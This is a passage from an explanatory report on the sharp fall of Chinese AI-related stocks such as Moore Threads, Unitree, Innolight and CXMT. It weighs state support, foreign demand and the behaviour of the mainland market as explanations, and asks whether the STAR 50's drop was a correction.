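| Model developers: Zhipu, MiniMax | Some, including computing vouchers | High at MiniMax: about 61% of revenue | Zhipu more than tenfold between January and 1 September | Zhipu had not collapsed by 1 September |
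| Internet platforms: Alibaba, Tencent | Low: they mostly spend profits and borrowed money | Low: Goldman Sachs puts domestic revenue at 90–95% | No figure on the same basis | Not among the large losers Reuters named |

State support does not consistently explain which shares fell the most. The optical companies had the least to gain from state orders, but their shares fell the most. State shareholders own more than a third of CXMT, whose shares fell the least among the listed chipmakers. Unitree and the accelerator companies do fit the explanation, since they had strong state support, extraordinary first-day gains and heavy losses.

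The comparison is limited because the falls start from different dates, and a share that begins trading at seven times its offer price has further to fall than one that has risen over two years. State support is also hard to classify as "high" or "low". Innolight's mainland shareholders may have been responding to the same official enthusiasm as Unitree's.

Dependence on foreign demand does not explain much better how the shares performed. It fits the optical companies, but Moore Threads and MetaX lost about half their value even though they sell mainly in China.

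The big losers are all mainland-listed stocks that were popular with small investors and priced for years of rapid growth. Zhipu, by contrast, is listed in Hong Kong, and its shares were still far above their offer price two months into the mainland crash. One company is thin evidence, but it suggests that the mainland stock market, with its many small investors and limits on short-selling, is a more likely cause than subsidies for the AI industry.

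### Was it only a correction?

Some professional investors saw the fall as a chance to buy. In October Goldman Sachs put Innolight and CXMT among dozens of Chinese AI shares on a revised list of recommendations, The Straits Times reports. William Bratton, a strategist at BNP Paribas, said the market offered opportunities to careful buyers. Others said the sell-off was unsurprising and did not threaten long-term market reforms. The analysts in CNA's report thought it would not necessarily cause trouble for the global market either.

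After large gains, the STAR 50 fell roughly to its level at the beginning of 2026, though many of its companies had increased their profits since then. It is therefore reasonable to call the fall a correction, even though 40% is twice the usual threshold for a bear market.

However, shares were still expensive. Relative to profits, the STAR 50 cost more than three times as much as the Nasdaq 100, and investors told Reuters they feared further losses. Many mainland investors were waiting for lower prices or looking at other industries. Hong Hao, the chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, expected the crash to stop many companies from listing, which would make it harder for them to raise money.

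Both sides can be right, because they are largely talking about different shares. Innolight and CXMT have large profits, and CXMT's shares looked cheap relative to its profits. Someone can recommend buying them without defending the prices of Moore Threads or Unitree. Bratton's advice was also meant for careful investors, so it is consistent with many shares being poor value.

Foreign fund managers were also undecided. Despite their recent selling, Asian funds still held more Chinese shares than their benchmarks called for, according to HSBC. On 1 December, after the government's rescue measures, the STAR 50 was only about 3% above its late-October level.
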